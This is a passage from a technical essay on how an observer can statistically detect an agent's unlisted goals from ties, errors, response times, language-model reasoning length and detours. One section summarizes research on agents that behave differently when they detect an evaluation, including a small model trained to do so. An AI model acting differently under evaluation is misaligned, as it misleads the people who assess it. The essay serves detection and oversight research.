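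More data can compensate for more directions. Janssen (2003), in *Which power of goodness of fit tests can really be expected*, considers the test with the best worst-case power over d directions and finds that the deviation it needs grows in proportion to d^(1/4). With 16 times as many directions, the deviation must be twice as large, or the observer needs about four times as many runs to detect the same deviation. Balakrishnan and Wasserman (2017), in *Hypothesis Testing for High-Dimensional Multinomials*, report the same rate when the data fall into d categories and the test must detect any departure of a given total size. They also point out that without an assumption about the departure, such as smoothness, no test for continuous data has useful power against everything beyond a given distance from the model.

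Tests that look neutral are also more sensitive to some differences than to others. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between an observed and a predicted distribution, is most sensitive to a shift in the median, according to Janssen's earlier paper. An observer who applies it to path lengths is mainly testing whether the typical path is longer or shorter than predicted. If path length is one of the model's features, fitting the model will already have removed most of that difference.

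Sepehri (2016), in *New Tests of Uniformity on the Compact Classical Groups*, compared four tests of whether an algorithm produces truly random rotations, using samples of 200 matrices. A test based on the matrices' eigenvalues was the best of the four on two benchmark algorithms that had not run for long enough. But when he applied the tests to a single iteration of a third algorithm, only a test that used the whole matrix could detect the problem. The eigenvalue test and the other two had no power. An analyst who relied on the benchmarks would have chosen the wrong test for the third algorithm.

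### How a prior over unlisted goals breaks the tie

The tie between statistics depends on all directions being equally likely. If the observer thinks some are more likely than others, the single statistic with the highest average signal is the direction that plausible unlisted goals have most in common.

Suppose there are ten equally likely unlisted goals, each of which could produce a deviation of 3 standard errors. If they are unrelated, a statistic aimed at one of them captures all of the signal for that goal and none for the others, or 10% on average. Suppose instead that any two of the goals have a correlation of 0.5 after removing the candidates' features, because they all partly reward the same behavior. A statistic aimed at one goal then also captures a quarter of the signal for each of the others, which raises its average to 33%. The sum of all ten goals captures 55% of the signal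 whichever goal is present. A two-sided 5% test has about 60% power with the sum, compared with an average of 38% with the single goal. Gathering resources is a plausible example of such shared behavior, since many different goals require them.

The observer in this example can have a prior over unlisted goals without naming any of them, because it needs to know only what the ten goals have in common. Someone who expects that most unlisted goals would make an agent collect things can count what it collects. The test will be weak if that expectation is wrong. Bickel and colleagues accept this risk. They think that prior information matters even more in testing than in estimation, and call it "hopeless" to expect reasonable power in more than a few perpendicular directions. Their tests put most of their power in a few directions that matter for the problem and keep some for gross departures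 elsewhere.

### An example with three possible goals

To see how far an observer should concentrate on the most likely direction, suppose exactly one of three unlisted goals is at work, with probabilities of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. The goals are uncorrelated after removing the candidates' features, and whichever is present produces a deviation of 3 standard errors in its own direction. Each goal could also stand for a family of goals that share a direction.

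A two-sided 5% test of the likeliest direction raises an alarm beyond 1.96 standard errors. It has 85% power against the likeliest goal. If one of the other goals is at work, the alarm rate is 5%, the same as if there were no unlisted goal at all. The average power is

0.6 × 85% + 0.4 × 5% = 53%.

The observer could instead test all three directions with a Bonferroni correction, which raises the threshold for each test to 2.39 standard errors. This gives 74% power against every goal, compared with 71% for a chi-square test with three degrees of freedom. Both methods lose some power against the most likely goal but gain far more against the other two.

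| Test | Likeliest goal | Each of the other goals | Average | Equal mixture of all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likeliest direction only | 85% | 5% | 53% | 41% |
| Sum of the three directions | 41% | 41% | 41% | 85% |
| Three tests, 1.67% each | 74% | 74% | 74% | 58% |
| Three tests, 3%, 1% and 1% | 80% | 68% | 75% | 57% |
| Chi-square test | 71% | 71% | 71% | 71% |

The fourth row uses the prior to divide the false alarm rate unevenly, with 3% for the likeliest direction and 1% for each of the others. This raises the average power by only about one percentage point over an even split. The prior is much more useful for deciding which directions to test, since the test has only 5% power against any direction left out.

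The last column covers an agent that pursues all three goals equally, with a combined deviation of 3 standard errors. The deviation in each separate test is then only 1.7 standard errors, and the power of the Bonferroni tests falls to 58%. The chi-square test keeps the same power because it depends only on the combined size of the deviation. It is therefore safer when several weak goals may act together, though separate tests are slightly better at finding one strong goal. The sum of the three directions has high power against the equal mixture but only 41% against any single goal. It would also miss a mixture of goals whose effects on the sum cancel out.

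The three-way tests still cannot detect a fourth goal that is uncorrelated with the other three. Their power against it is 5%.

### Goals that produce the same behavior

All these calculations assume that the unlisted goal changes behavior in some way that the candidates cannot reproduce. If g̃ is zero, no statistic has any power, however many runs the observer collects.

Skalse and Abate (2024) show in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that two reward functions produce the same Boltzmann behavior if and only if they differ by a combination of potential shaping and S′-redistribution. Even an observer who knows the probability of every action in every state cannot tell such reward functions apart.

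Potential shaping gives an agent reward for entering a state and takes away the same amount when it leaves. For example, an agent might gain one unit of reward when it picks up a key and lose one when it puts the key down. If it has to put the key down before the end of every run, the two always cancel, and the agent behaves as if it had no interest in keys. An agent that discounts future rewards would also have to lose a little reward for each step it holds the key, and the right amount depends on its discount rate.

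S′-redistribution changes the rewards for the possible outcomes of an action but keeps their average the same. Suppose a lever opens either a red room or a blue room with equal probability. An agent that gains one unit of reward from the red room and loses one from the blue room expects zero reward from pulling the lever, so it pulls the lever exactly as often as an agent that does not care about the color.

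If an agent always acts optimally, even more goals lead to the same behavior, because its choices show which actions are best but not how much better they are than the alternatives.

Such goals can lead to different behavior when the environment changes. If the observer rigs the lever to open the red room 80% of the time, the agent that likes red expects to gain 0.6 from each pull, while the indifferent agent still expects zero. Skalse and Abate prove that a reward function inferred under one set of transition probabilities may lead to the wrong actions under any other, however similar. Potential shaping causes the same problem if the discount rate changes. These worst-case results show that some equivalent reward functions lead to completely different behavior after a tiny change, but not that an agent is likely to have one of them.

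Real observers watch an agent in only some situations, so many more goals can match the candidates. Santos-Grueiro (2026) calls this normative indistinguishability in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* and applies it to safety tests of language models. His theorem depends on three assumptions.

- The evaluator observes only a finite set of interactions.
- The agent can condition its behavior on signs that it is being evaluated.
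- Two hypotheses about the agent produce identical behavior in all the observed interactions and different behavior elsewhere.

By the theorem, no test of the observed behavior can tell the two hypotheses apart. The third assumption already implies this, and the proof hardly needs the other two. For example, an observer cannot detect an agent's taste for strawberries in a room without strawberries, whether or not the agent knows that anyone is watching. The theorem is correct, but it does not show whether such pairs of hypotheses are common or plausible, which an observer needs to know.

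Santos-Grueiro compares two agents in a simulated grid with lava. The first always avoids the lava, while the second takes a risky shortcut whenever there are few guardrails. Over 100,000 runs with guardrails everywhere, the first agent failed 0.009% of the time and the second 0.008%. When only half the layouts had guardrails, the first failed 0.024% of the time and the second 48.4%. The comparison uses only one statistic, the failure rate, so it does not establish that the agents behaved identically in other ways when the guardrails were present.

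For the second example, Santos-Grueiro trained a small language model to output one label when its instructions announced an evaluation and another when they announced deployment. With the exact wording used in training, the model gave the intended label every time, even for new prompts. With reworded announcements, it did so in only 15.9% of 2,880 cases, and two thirds of its outputs contained no valid label. He takes this as a sign that a standard evaluation reveals little. An evaluator who varied the wording would have noticed that something was wrong, but would not have learned what, because the model correctly gave the deployment label only once in response to the reworded prompts.

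He also derives a limit on how far an agent's behavior can differ between evaluation and deployment. If the agent can learn which of the two it is in only through some signal, the difference in the probability of any action is at most

√(2I),

where I is the information that the signal carries about the setting, measured in nats, with both settings equally likely beforehand. At I = 0.02 the difference is at most 20 percentage points, and at zero the agent has to behave the same way in both. An observer who cannot test every situation can therefore still limit what an unlisted goal could hide, by making the observed situations hard to distinguish from the rest.

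## Measuring single actions: ties, errors and hesitations

An observer can discover an unlisted goal from a single choice by looking at which option the agent takes when several are equally good, which mistakes it makes, and how long it hesitates. The tie between the two routes around the wall was easy to spot because the room is symmetrical, but in a larger environment the observer needs a systematic way to find ties.

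### Finding ties

The search uses the action values Q_g(s, a) that the observer computed to fit the model.

1. Keep every candidate goal whose posterior probability is above some cutoff, such as 1%.
2. In each situation the agent faced, rank the available actions by value under each of these goals.
3. Keep the situations in which the same two or more actions come out on top under every goal, with values that differ by less than a small tolerance δ.
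4. Label the tied actions by something that no candidate goal takes into account. Possible labels include whether an action leads toward a nearby object, which side it is on, the color of the floor there, or how many rooms the agent can still reach afterward.

Ties are rare when the candidate list is long. In the room with the key, for example, a candidate target in the left half would favor the left-hand route and break the tie, unless the recorded runs had already ruled that candidate out.

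If every step costs one unit, equally long routes have exactly equal values and δ can be close to zero. Values from an approximation, such as a neural network, almost never match exactly. In the Boltzmann model, a gap of δ raises the better action's share of the choices from 1/2 to about 1/2 + βδ/4. Over n choices this share has a standard error of 1/(2√n), so a tolerance δ below 1/(2β√n) keeps the bias under a quarter of a standard error. With β = 2 and 400 ties, this limit is 1/80 of a step.

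The observer can search the whole record for ties without biasing the test, because choices at ties have no direct effect on the posterior. But the observer has to fix the labels before looking at what the agent chose, because someone who has seen the choices can nearly always find something the chosen options have in common, such as being closer to a plant. If the observer tries 20 unrelated labels at the 5% level, the probability of at least one false alarm is 64%.

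An observer who doesn't know which features matter can use half of the runs to choose a label and the other half to test it. The test loses some statistical power because it uses fewer runs. For the agent that passed the key in 30 of 40 runs, testing on 20 runs with the same rate of passing the key would reduce the deviation from 3.2 standard errors to 2.2.

### The chance level of a tie statistic

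Let x_t be 1 if the agent takes a labeled action at tie t and 0 if it takes one of the other tied actions. Let p_t be the probability of a labeled action under the model. The statistic is

T = Σ (x_t − p_t), with standard error √(Σ p_t(1 − p_t)).

If k of the m tied actions have the label, the Boltzmann model gives p_t = k/m. The standard error formula holds even when earlier choices determine which ties the agent meets later, because the observer computes p_t for the situations that actually came up.

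The chance level for a whole run is rarely one half. Suppose an agent starts in the corner of an open room, its target is three squares to the right and one square up, and a coin lies directly below the target. There are four shortest paths, and only one passes the coin. The agent takes that path if it goes right at three ties in a row, which has a probability of 1/8 in the action form of the model. Over 40 runs, the agent should pass the coin about 5 times. If it passes the coin 10 times, the one-sided p-value is 0.023, which suggests that the coin attracts it. An observer who assumed a chance level of one half would conclude that the agent avoids the coin. The trajectory form gives all four paths the same probability, so its expected number is 10.

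The chance level also depends on how the agent groups its options. In the Boltzmann model, the ratio of two actions' probabilities depends only on the values of those two actions, a property economists call independence from irrelevant alternatives. This lets the observer ignore occasions when the agent took some inferior third action. But if two of three tied doors open into the same room, the model predicts that the agent enters that room two thirds of the time, whereas an agent that first picks a room and then a door would enter it half the time. Brathwaite examined a car-choice model whose designers doubted that this property held before they saw any data.

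Brathwaite used a similar count to check that model. In the survey, 835 households chose a regular car that cost two cents a mile to run, and 96% of the simulated data sets had fewer. The model already included running costs, so this check can also find problems with features that are on the observer's list. Total market shares would be a poor statistic for some models, because a multinomial logit with a separate constant for each product always reproduces them. Similarly, a goal model with a left-right bias parameter will fit the total number of left turns.

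### Biases at ties that have nothing to do with goals

The observer can detect a fixed rule, such as always trying left first, if the key is not always on the same side. Suppose the key is on the left in 30 ties and on the right in 10. A program with this rule will pass the key 30 times out of 40, the same count as in the original example, but it will also go left in the 10 ties where the key is on the right. An agent that likes keys would go left more often when the key is on the left than when it is on the right.

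Options with equal value may also look unequal to an agent that plans only a short way ahead. In the planner that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues use, the search picks the next state to explore with probability proportional to exp(−f/γ), where f is the cost so far plus a rough estimate of the remaining distance, and γ sets how random the search is. Two routes can be equally long even though one starts toward the target and the other starts away from it. If their values of f differ by two steps and γ = 2, the search picks the more direct-looking route about 2.7 times as often. The observer can simulate this planner to find the chance level, or use only ties between mirror-image routes, which look equally direct.

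Habit makes the choices depend on each other. Suppose an agent repeats its previous choice half the time and otherwise picks a side at random. Over 40 runs, the standard deviation of the number of left turns rises from 3.2 to 5.4, so a count of 30 is only 1.9 standard deviations above the mean. If an agent goes left in 30 of 40 runs and its choices are independent, it should switch sides between consecutive runs about 15 times. Far fewer switches suggest habit, and moving the key to the other side would test for it more directly.

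### The direction of errors

Ties may be scarce, but most records contain errors, meaning actions that are worse than the best one under every remaining candidate. Fitting β mostly accounts for the overall error rate. But if the model is right, the direction of the errors should be unrelated to features that no candidate includes, after adjusting for how much worse each error is than the best action.

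The formula for T also works for errors, except that p_t now comes from the full Boltzmann probabilities. Suppose that at every junction, a wrong turn toward a window makes the route one step longer and a wrong turn toward a painting makes it two steps longer. With β = ln 4, the best action, the turn toward the window and the turn toward the painting have relative probabilities of 1, 1/4 and 1/16. Out of 50 errors, about 40 should therefore lead toward the window and 10 toward the painting, with a standard deviation of 2.8. If the agent makes 25 errors in each direction, it has made 15 more turns toward the painting than predicted, an excess of 5.3 standard deviations, even though the even split may look like no preference. The split implies that the agent values turning toward the painting at about one step.

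The predicted split in this example depends on β, which the observer has to estimate. At β = 1, only 73% of the errors would lead toward the window. If two errors are equally bad, the predicted split between them is even for every β, so the observer should compare equally bad errors where possible. Where this isn't possible, the observer can use a method that Brathwaite applies to choice models, which sorts the choices into about ten groups by predicted probability and compares the predicted and observed frequencies within each group. An observer could do this separately for choices near keys and for all the others. Using more groups makes the predicted probabilities within each group more similar but leaves fewer choices in each.

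A key might also cause errors by distracting the agent or blocking its view. In the example of the agent with 13 errors beside keys, the worse option always led past the key, so distraction and attraction would both produce extra errors. The observer can tell them apart by adding choices in which the better option leads past the key. Distraction should raise the error rate there too, whereas attraction should lower it.

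An agent can also make errors by failing to act on correct information. *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight language model from OpenAI, in a grid with a key, a locked door and a goal square. In three cases, the model correctly reported that a wall blocked its way but walked into it anyway. A Boltzmann model fitted to the agent's choices predicted only 45.2% of its actions in held-out situations, compared with 25% for random guessing among the four actions. Even if such an agent has no unlisted goal, an observer should expect it to make many errors that do not fit the Boltzmann pattern.

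### Models that predict how long a choice takes

Hesitation can mean a pause before an action, a step back, repeated looks at an option or, in a language model, a long stretch of reasoning text. The Boltzmann model leaves out the time or effort an agent spends planning, so to interpret hesitation the observer has to add a model of how the agent reaches a decision.

The drift diffusion model, a standard model in psychology, treats a choice between two options as a gradual accumulation of noisy evidence. The balance of evidence x starts at zero and changes according to

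dx = μ dt + σ dW,

where dW is random noise and σ is its size. The drift μ is k(u_a − u_b), so evidence builds up faster when the options' values u_a and u_b are further apart. The agent chooses option a when x reaches a threshold θ and option b when it reaches −θ. A higher threshold represents a more cautious agent.

This model contains the Boltzmann model. The probability that x reaches the upper threshold first is

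P(a) = 1 / (1 + exp(−2kθ(u_a − u_b)/σ²)),

which is the Boltzmann formula for two options with β = 2kθ/σ². The drift diffusion model also predicts the time. If the options differ in value by d, the average decision time as a share of the time at a tie is

tanh(βd/2) / (βd/2).

At β = 2, a choice takes 76% as long as a tie when the options differ in value by one step, and 33% as long when they differ by three. The agent should therefore be slow when the options are close in value. A slow choice at a tie is consistent with every candidate goal, but a slow choice counts against the whole candidate set when every goal in it implies a large difference in value between the options.

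Suppose fetching a key would add two steps to the agent's path, and no candidate goal requires the key. The table shows the model's predictions for an agent with β = 2.

| Agent | Fetches the key | Average decision time, compared with a tie |
|---|---|---|
| No interest in the key | 1.8% | 48% |
| Key worth half a step | 4.7% | 60% |
| Key worth two steps | 50% | 100% |
| Key worth four steps | 98.2% | 48% |
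| No interest, but threshold 25% higher | 0.7% | 62% |

An agent that values the key at half a step rarely fetches it but takes about 25% longer to decide. Over 100 such choices, its average decision time would be 3.8 standard errors above the prediction, while the number of keys fetched would be only 2.2 above. Timing can therefore be better evidence of a weak goal than choices are. These figures assume the drift diffusion model is correct and the observer knows how long the agent normally takes, perhaps from choices without a key. Real response times also include time for seeing and moving, which adds noise.

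An agent hesitates most when it values the key about as much as what it must give up to get it. If it values the key much more, it decides quickly, but the observer can then see the goal in its choices.

A cautious agent with no interest in the key is also slow. Error rates distinguish caution from an unlisted goal, because caution reduces errors while an unlisted goal makes apparent errors more common.

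At a tie, an unlisted goal speeds up the decision instead. In the two-route room, a key worth 0.55 of a step would shorten the decision by only about 9%, and habit would probably shorten it too, so the route count is a much better statistic there.

### What people infer from response times

*Revealed strength of preference* (Konovalov and Krajbich, 2019) reports that response times often get shorter as a preference gets stronger. Gates, Callaway and colleagues tested whether people use this relationship to work out what others want (*A rational model of people's inferences about others' preferences*, 2021). They applied Bayes' theorem to the drift diffusion model to predict what an ideal observer would infer from a choice and the time it took.

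In the first experiment, 415 participants watched videos of someone choosing between the contents of two bowls after 3, 5, 7 or 9 seconds. On a scale where 0 meant no preference and 50 a strong preference, each additional second lowered the preference participants inferred for the chosen item by 2.87 points. About 10% of participants reported the strongest possible preference regardless of how long the choice took.

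The second experiment is closer to the search for unlisted goals, because some of the choices did not by themselves show which of two options the person preferred. A person chose A over B in three seconds and A over C in nine, and 478 participants predicted whether the person would choose B or C. Because the person hesitated longer over C, the model predicts that they like C more than B. Participants leaned toward C by 8.0 points on a scale from −50 to 50. When the person instead chose B over A quickly and C over A slowly, participants leaned toward B by 14.5 points, although the model predicted equally strong inferences in both cases. When the choices alone settled the order of B and C, participants leaned by 22.3 and 25.2 points.

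Gates and colleagues then described the decision-maker as either cautious or careless. The model predicts that a quick choice by a cautious person is especially strong evidence of a preference. In three versions of the experiment, each with about 480 participants, people inferred stronger preferences from faster choices and from more cautious decision-makers. The predicted interaction between speed and caution was significant only in the text-message version (p = 0.038). In the video version, the actor always looked focused, and 44% of participants failed a planned check that they had taken in the description.

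These experiments test how people interpret response times. They don't test whether the interpretations are accurate, because the videos were staged and the actor had no real preference. The results still show that observers can extract information from timing when choices are uninformative, and a goal-inference program could make the same calculation.

### Planning time, reversals and repeated looks

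The drift diffusion model suits a choice between two visible options. An agent that has to find a route may instead pause because the route is hard to find. Zhang, Kemp and Lipovetzky (2024), in *Human Goal Recognition as Bayesian Inference*, predicted these pauses using a planner with limited lookahead, converting its search steps into seconds. They asked people to solve puzzles from Sokoban, a game in which the player pushes boxes to target squares.

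At the first real choice in one set of puzzles, people took 2.84 seconds on average when the goal was easy and 7.75 seconds when it was hard. The planner predicted 1.41 and 8.24 seconds. In another set, having two good paths instead of one raised the average only from 5.94 to 6.83 seconds. A tie between routes may therefore cause much less delay than the drift diffusion model suggests, perhaps because a planner can stop as soon as it finds one good path.

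The participants also watched another player's moves and judged which of two goals that player had. Before seeing any moves, they gave the easy goal an average probability of 0.69. This rose to 0.86 after a quick move but only to 0.75 after a long pause. When the alternative was a goal with two good paths, the pause made almost no difference. Adding timing to the statistical models of these judgments improved the fit for easy goals but not overall.

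Zhang and colleagues gave their participants a harder goal that could explain the pause. If the real goal is not among the candidates, the pause may fit none of them, and a predictive check can detect the misfit. The best places to look are choices with a large gap in value and an obvious route, which both timing models predict will be quick.

The observer takes the logarithm of each decision time at these easy choices, then uses regression to remove the effects of the value gap, the number of options and the length of the route. The statistic is the average residual at choices near an ignored object minus the average residual at other choices. Shuffling the labels "near" and "not near" among similar choices gives the statistic's distribution when the object has no effect. If the log times have a standard deviation of 0.6, detecting a 25% slowdown at three standard errors takes about 130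 choices in each group.

A cluttered or unfamiliar scene can also slow an agent down, so slowing near keys is stronger evidence of a goal involving keys if equally conspicuous objects don't slow the agent. Repeated looks need the same comparison, because a bright object attracts attention whether or not the agent wants it.

Interpreting reversals also requires a planning model. The agent that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe plans only a short way ahead, so it may walk past a key, discover that it needs the key for a second door, and turn back. Under a goal model without planning limits, these extra steps would look like errors, or possibly a sign of another goal. The observer can simulate how often the bounded planner turns back at each place, then test whether the real agent turns back more often than simulated near objects that no candidate goal requires.

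### Reasoning length in language models

Reasoning models are language models that write out intermediate reasoning before they answer or act. Researchers usually measure the length of this reasoning in tokens, the word fragments that a model produces one at a time. Unlike time in seconds, the token count isn't affected by delays from busy servers, which have nothing to do with the model's choice.

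The most relevant evidence on difficult choices comes from *Humans and AI respond similarly to task difficulty* (Davidson, 2025). Davidson showed pairs of invented social media posts to 1,854 people and six reasoning models, and asked which post was more likely to violate a hate speech policy. When both posts contained the same slur, which removed the most obvious basis for choosing between them, people took 31% longer and the models wrote 51% to 306% more reasoning. Pairs of posts with similarly offensive language had a comparable effect. No pair had an objectively correct answer, and Davidson set the difficulty in advance instead of inferring it from the results.

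The correlation between human response times and reasoning length was only 0.15 to 0.19 for individual decisions, but it rose to between 0.85 and 0.93 when Davidson averaged over pairs with the same combination of slurs. Reasoning length is therefore weak evidence that a single choice was difficult, but its average over many similar situations can be strong evidence. The content of the reasoning may also help, since summaries of Gemini 2.5 Pro's reasoning mentioned replies and like counts more often when the slurs were identical.

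An observer can often run a language model many times from the same situation, which is rarely possible with a person. Arthur (2026), in *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning*, tested models on 160 questions about which of two explanations better fits a short story. Reasoning length correlated with human response times at 0.23 to 0.55 after controlling for question length. For three models, a stable correlation required averaging over 8, 18 and 19 runs per question, respectively.

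A model can reason for longer in an unfamiliar situation even when the choice is easy. In *Performative Thinking?*, Palod, Stechly and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model from scratch to reproduce the steps of a search algorithm on 500,000 mazes. They then gave it 100 empty grids, which are trivial to cross. It produced a valid path in only five and sometimes kept writing until it reached the 32,000-token limit. For mazes unlike those in training, *Beyond Semantics* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.02 between the length of the model's output and the number of steps the search algorithm needs.

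Davidson points out that many current models also learn from rewards for correct answers, which could teach them to adjust their reasoning to the problem. The maze model learned only by imitation, so its results may not carry over to these models. The results might still apply, which matters for goal inference because an out-of-place key makes a scene unfamiliar. A model might therefore reason for longer near the key even if the key is not its goal.

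Models also reason longer when they fail. In *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (Wang, 2026), models wrote about 2.2 times as much before wrong answers to visual puzzles as before right ones. Failed attempts were still longer when Wang compared different models on the same puzzle, whereas people spent longer on their successful attempts. The models' failed attempts also contained more phrases like "wait" and "let me reconsider", which an observer might mistake for signs of a difficult choice. If an agent makes more errors near keys, it will probably write more there too, so errors and reasoning length partly measure the same thing. Comparing reasoning length only among correct actions reduces this overlap.

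Some long reasoning is just repetition. *Building Multilingual Bridges* (2026) reports that the share of repeated phrases rises with the number of tokens, and that some models get stuck in loops. The observer can remove repeated passages before counting tokens. The observer should also compare counts only within one model and one setting, and count the tokens the model produced, because *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026) found that the amount of reasoning a user requests differs from the amount a model produces, in ways that vary between providers.

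The total length also includes text that a model writes after it has settled on an action. To find when the model settles, Okcu and colleagues cut off gpt-oss-20b's reasoning at many points, forced it to choose an action immediately and recorded the probability of each option. Over 1,276 decisions, the most probable action changed six times on average, and in the median case it stopped changing about halfway through the reasoning. *Think Before You Lie* (2026) also finds that models facing honesty dilemmas reach a decision long before they finish reasoning.

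An observer with this kind of access can count the tokens before the leading action stops changing, or record which actions led before then. Suppose every candidate goal favors going straight on, but the leading action keeps switching to a turn toward the key. These switches suggest that the key attracts the agent, even if the agent always goes straight on in the end.

However, the leading action is easy to influence. When Okcu and colleagues added a sentence asserting that the second most likely action was correct, the model switched to it in every case where the action it eventually took had a probability below 0.7, and in 62.5% of cases where that probability was at least 0.95. A neutral sentence changed the leading action only 9.6% of the time. A switch toward the key may therefore result only from a mention of turning that way in the reasoning just before it, so the observer should compare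 it with what happens after mentions of turning toward other objects.

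## Measuring whole trajectories: detours, order of visits and time spent

An agent can make each choice as often as the goal model predicts and still combine its choices in a way that is very unlikely under the model. A trajectory-level statistic can detect such combinations because it is computed from a whole run, for example from the run's extra length or the order in which the agent visits places.

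### Choices that depend on each other

Suppose an agent faces ten ties between going left and going right in each run. It goes left at all ten in half of its runs and right at all ten in the other half. Each tie taken alone fits the Boltzmann model, because the agent goes left there in half of the runs. But the model also treats the ten choices as independent, so all ten should match in only 2 of every 1,024 runs. An observer who watches 40 runs should expect about 0.08 runs like this, but with this agent all 40 are.

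The independence comes from the model's structure. Laidlaw and Dragan (2022), in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, point out that once the current situation is known, the agent's earlier actions don't change the model's prediction for the next one. An observer can test this with the same quantities as in the tie statistic, where x_t is 1 if the agent takes the labeled action at tie t and p_t is the probability that it does:

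D = Σ (x_t − p_t)(x_{t−1} − p_{t−1}).

The sum covers pairs of consecutive ties in the same run, and its expected value under the model is zero. If every p_t is 1/2 and there are m pairs, its standard error is √m/4. An agent that repeats its previous turn 60% of the time would still go left half the time at each tie. Over 40 runs with nine pairs each, it would make about 216 repeats, which is 3.8 standard errors above the 180 expected under the model.

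D compares only neighboring choices. *A comparison of statistical models for short categorical or ordinal time series* describes other tests for short sequences, which count the unbroken stretches of the same choice or measure the longest one. In ten fair left-right choices, the longest stretch averages 3.7 choices.

Dependence can have causes other than a goal. Laidlaw and Dragan attribute much of it to people's habits and other consistent biases. In their example, someone takes route A to work four days in a row although route B is shorter. The Boltzmann model predicts route B on the fifth day. Their alternative assigns each policy (a rule for how to act in every situation) a probability proportional to exp(β × the policy's expected reward). After four days of route A, it predicts route A.

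A fixed habit would not explain the agent with the ten ties, because an agent with a fixed habit would turn the same way at a given tie in every run. Something must change between runs and stay the same within them. The agent may repeat whatever turn it makes first, or it may be following something that moves, such as a cat that sits on a different side of the building each day. The observer can check whether the side the agent chose matches anything else that differed between runs.

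Adding up a whole run can also hide a bias that a statistic of single choices would detect. Suppose only one of the ten ties has a key on its left, and the agent goes left there 70% of the time but shows no preference at the other nine. Over 50 runs, it goes left at the key about 35 times instead of the 25 expected by chance, a deviation of 2.8 standard errors. Its total number of left turns is about 260 out of 500 instead of 250, a deviation of only 0.9 standard errors. A two-sided 5% test has about 80% power with the count at the key and 15% with the total. In general, mixing one biased tie with m − 1 similar unbiased ones divides the deviation, measured in standard errors, by √m.

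### Extra length

The most common trajectory-level statistic is the extra length of a run compared with the cheapest route to the inferred goal,

E(τ, g) = c(τ) − d(s_0, g),

where c(τ) is the cost of the run and d(s_0, g) is the lowest possible cost of reaching g from the starting point. Extra length depends on the goal, so the observer has to recompute it for each goal drawn from the posterior.

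If every step costs one unit and each action has a certain outcome, the extra length of a run that reaches the goal is also

E(τ, g) = Σ [1 + d(s_{t+1}, g) − d(s_t, g)],

because the intermediate distances cancel. Each bracket is the value the agent gave up at that step. A step along a cheapest route contributes 0, and a step directly away from the goal contributes 2. The total extra length therefore equals the total value given up, which a fitted β largely absorbs.

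In *Flexible route planning and rapid structure learning by mice in complex environments*, Pereira, Godinho and colleagues (2026) trained mice to run to whichever tower in a 6×6 grid was lit, and counted the steps they took beyond the shortest route. They fitted a model in which the probability of each move depends partly on how much closer it brings the mouse to the lit tower along the shortest path. The weight on this factor can change with experience. Mice simulated from the posterior improved at nearly the same pace as the real ones.

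The weight on shortest-path progress plays the same role here as β. Fitting it roughly matches the overall amount of progress and its trend with experience, so the agreement mainly tests the exact shape of the learning curves and the differences between mazes. If the mice had also been running to some towers for other reasons, the agreement on average extra length could have been just as good.

To learn more from extra length, an observer can split each run where it leaves and rejoins an optimal route, then add up the extra length of the detours that pass a particular object. The fitted β controls how common detours of a given length are overall, but not which objects they pass.

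### A detour past an unlisted object

Suppose an agent has a choice of two routes to its target. One is two steps longer and passes an object that no candidate goal takes into account. With β = 1 per step, the agent should take the longer route with probability

1 / (1 + exp(2)) = 11.9%,

or about 6 times in 50 runs, with a standard deviation of 2.3. It takes the longer route 14 times. This is about 3.5 standard errors too many, and the exact probability of 14 or more is 0.0017.

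This calculation assumes that the observer already knows β, perhaps from a long record in other places. If the observer fits β to these 50 runs instead, the odds of 36 to 14 give

β = ½ ln(36/14) = 0.47.

Agents simulated with this β take the longer route 14 times on average, so the misfit disappears and the observer concludes that the agent is careless.

The observer can separate carelessness from attraction by looking for plain detours, which are also two steps longer but pass nothing of interest. Suppose the agent had 50 chances to take a plain detour and took 6 of them. The model predicts the same rate for both kinds of detour whatever the value of β, so the 20 detours should split about 10 and 10. The 14 past the object are about 2 standard errors above expectation, with an exact one-sided p-value of 0.039.

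The signal is still present but weaker, because the observer now has to estimate the normal rate of detours from a small sample. More plain detours restore most of the lost strength, as the table shows for an agent that takes them 12% of the time.

| Source of the prediction | Expected detours past the object | Deviation of the observed 14, in standard errors |
|---|---|---|
| β known to be 1 | 6.0 | 3.5 |
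| β refitted to the same 50 runs | 14.0 | 0 |
| 50 chances to take a plain detour | 10.0 | 2.0 |
| 200 chances to take a plain detour | 7.6 | 2.8 |
| 500 chances to take a plain detour | 6.7 | 3.2 |

These figures come from a test that holds the total number of detours fixed. In an ordinary posterior predictive check, with β fitted to 50 chances of each kind, the 14 detours would be only about 1.2 standard deviations above the simulated average.

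### Detours that come from poor planning

Comparing detours involving the object with plain detours works only if an agent with no interest in the object would make both equally often. Planning mistakes can break this condition, and the Boltzmann model leaves them out because it treats errors as independent slips.

Suppose an agent walks six steps down a corridor, finds a locked door at the end, and walks back to fetch a key. At each step in the corridor, turning around would have left it two steps better off than going on. At β = 1, the Boltzmann model gives each further step a probability of 11.9%, and six in a row a probability of about 3 in a million. One such walk would set off an alarm, even though the agent may have wanted only what was behind the door and failed to think about the lock. The simulated agents have to make such mistakes too, or the observer will take forgetfulness for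 an unlisted goal.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' method, Sequential Inverse Plan Search, simulates an agent of this kind. Each time the agent plans, it draws a random search budget, the number of states it will explore before it stops searching. The budget averaged 38 in most of their experiments. When it runs out, the agent follows its unfinished plan to the last state it explored. It plans again only when it reaches the end of the plan or something unexpected happens. In their maze of doors, keys and gems, the rough distance estimate that guides the search ignores locked doors.

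Walks that end at locked doors are common in the simulations, so they no longer cause an alarm. Detours past an object beside an open corridor remain rare, because the rough distance estimate does not mislead the search there. An excess of detours there is better evidence of an unlisted goal than a large total number of detours.

A drawback of the more realistic planner is that its parameters can account for detours, just as β can. In the formula Zhi-Xuan and colleagues use for the search budget, lowering the probability of continuing the search from 0.95 to 0.8 cuts the average budget from 38 states to 8. An observer who fits this probability to an agent that keeps going out of its way to look at keys may conclude that the agent is shortsighted. The observer can again guard against this mistake by comparing the agent's behavior near keys with its behavior in places where the layout is equally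 misleading but there is no key.

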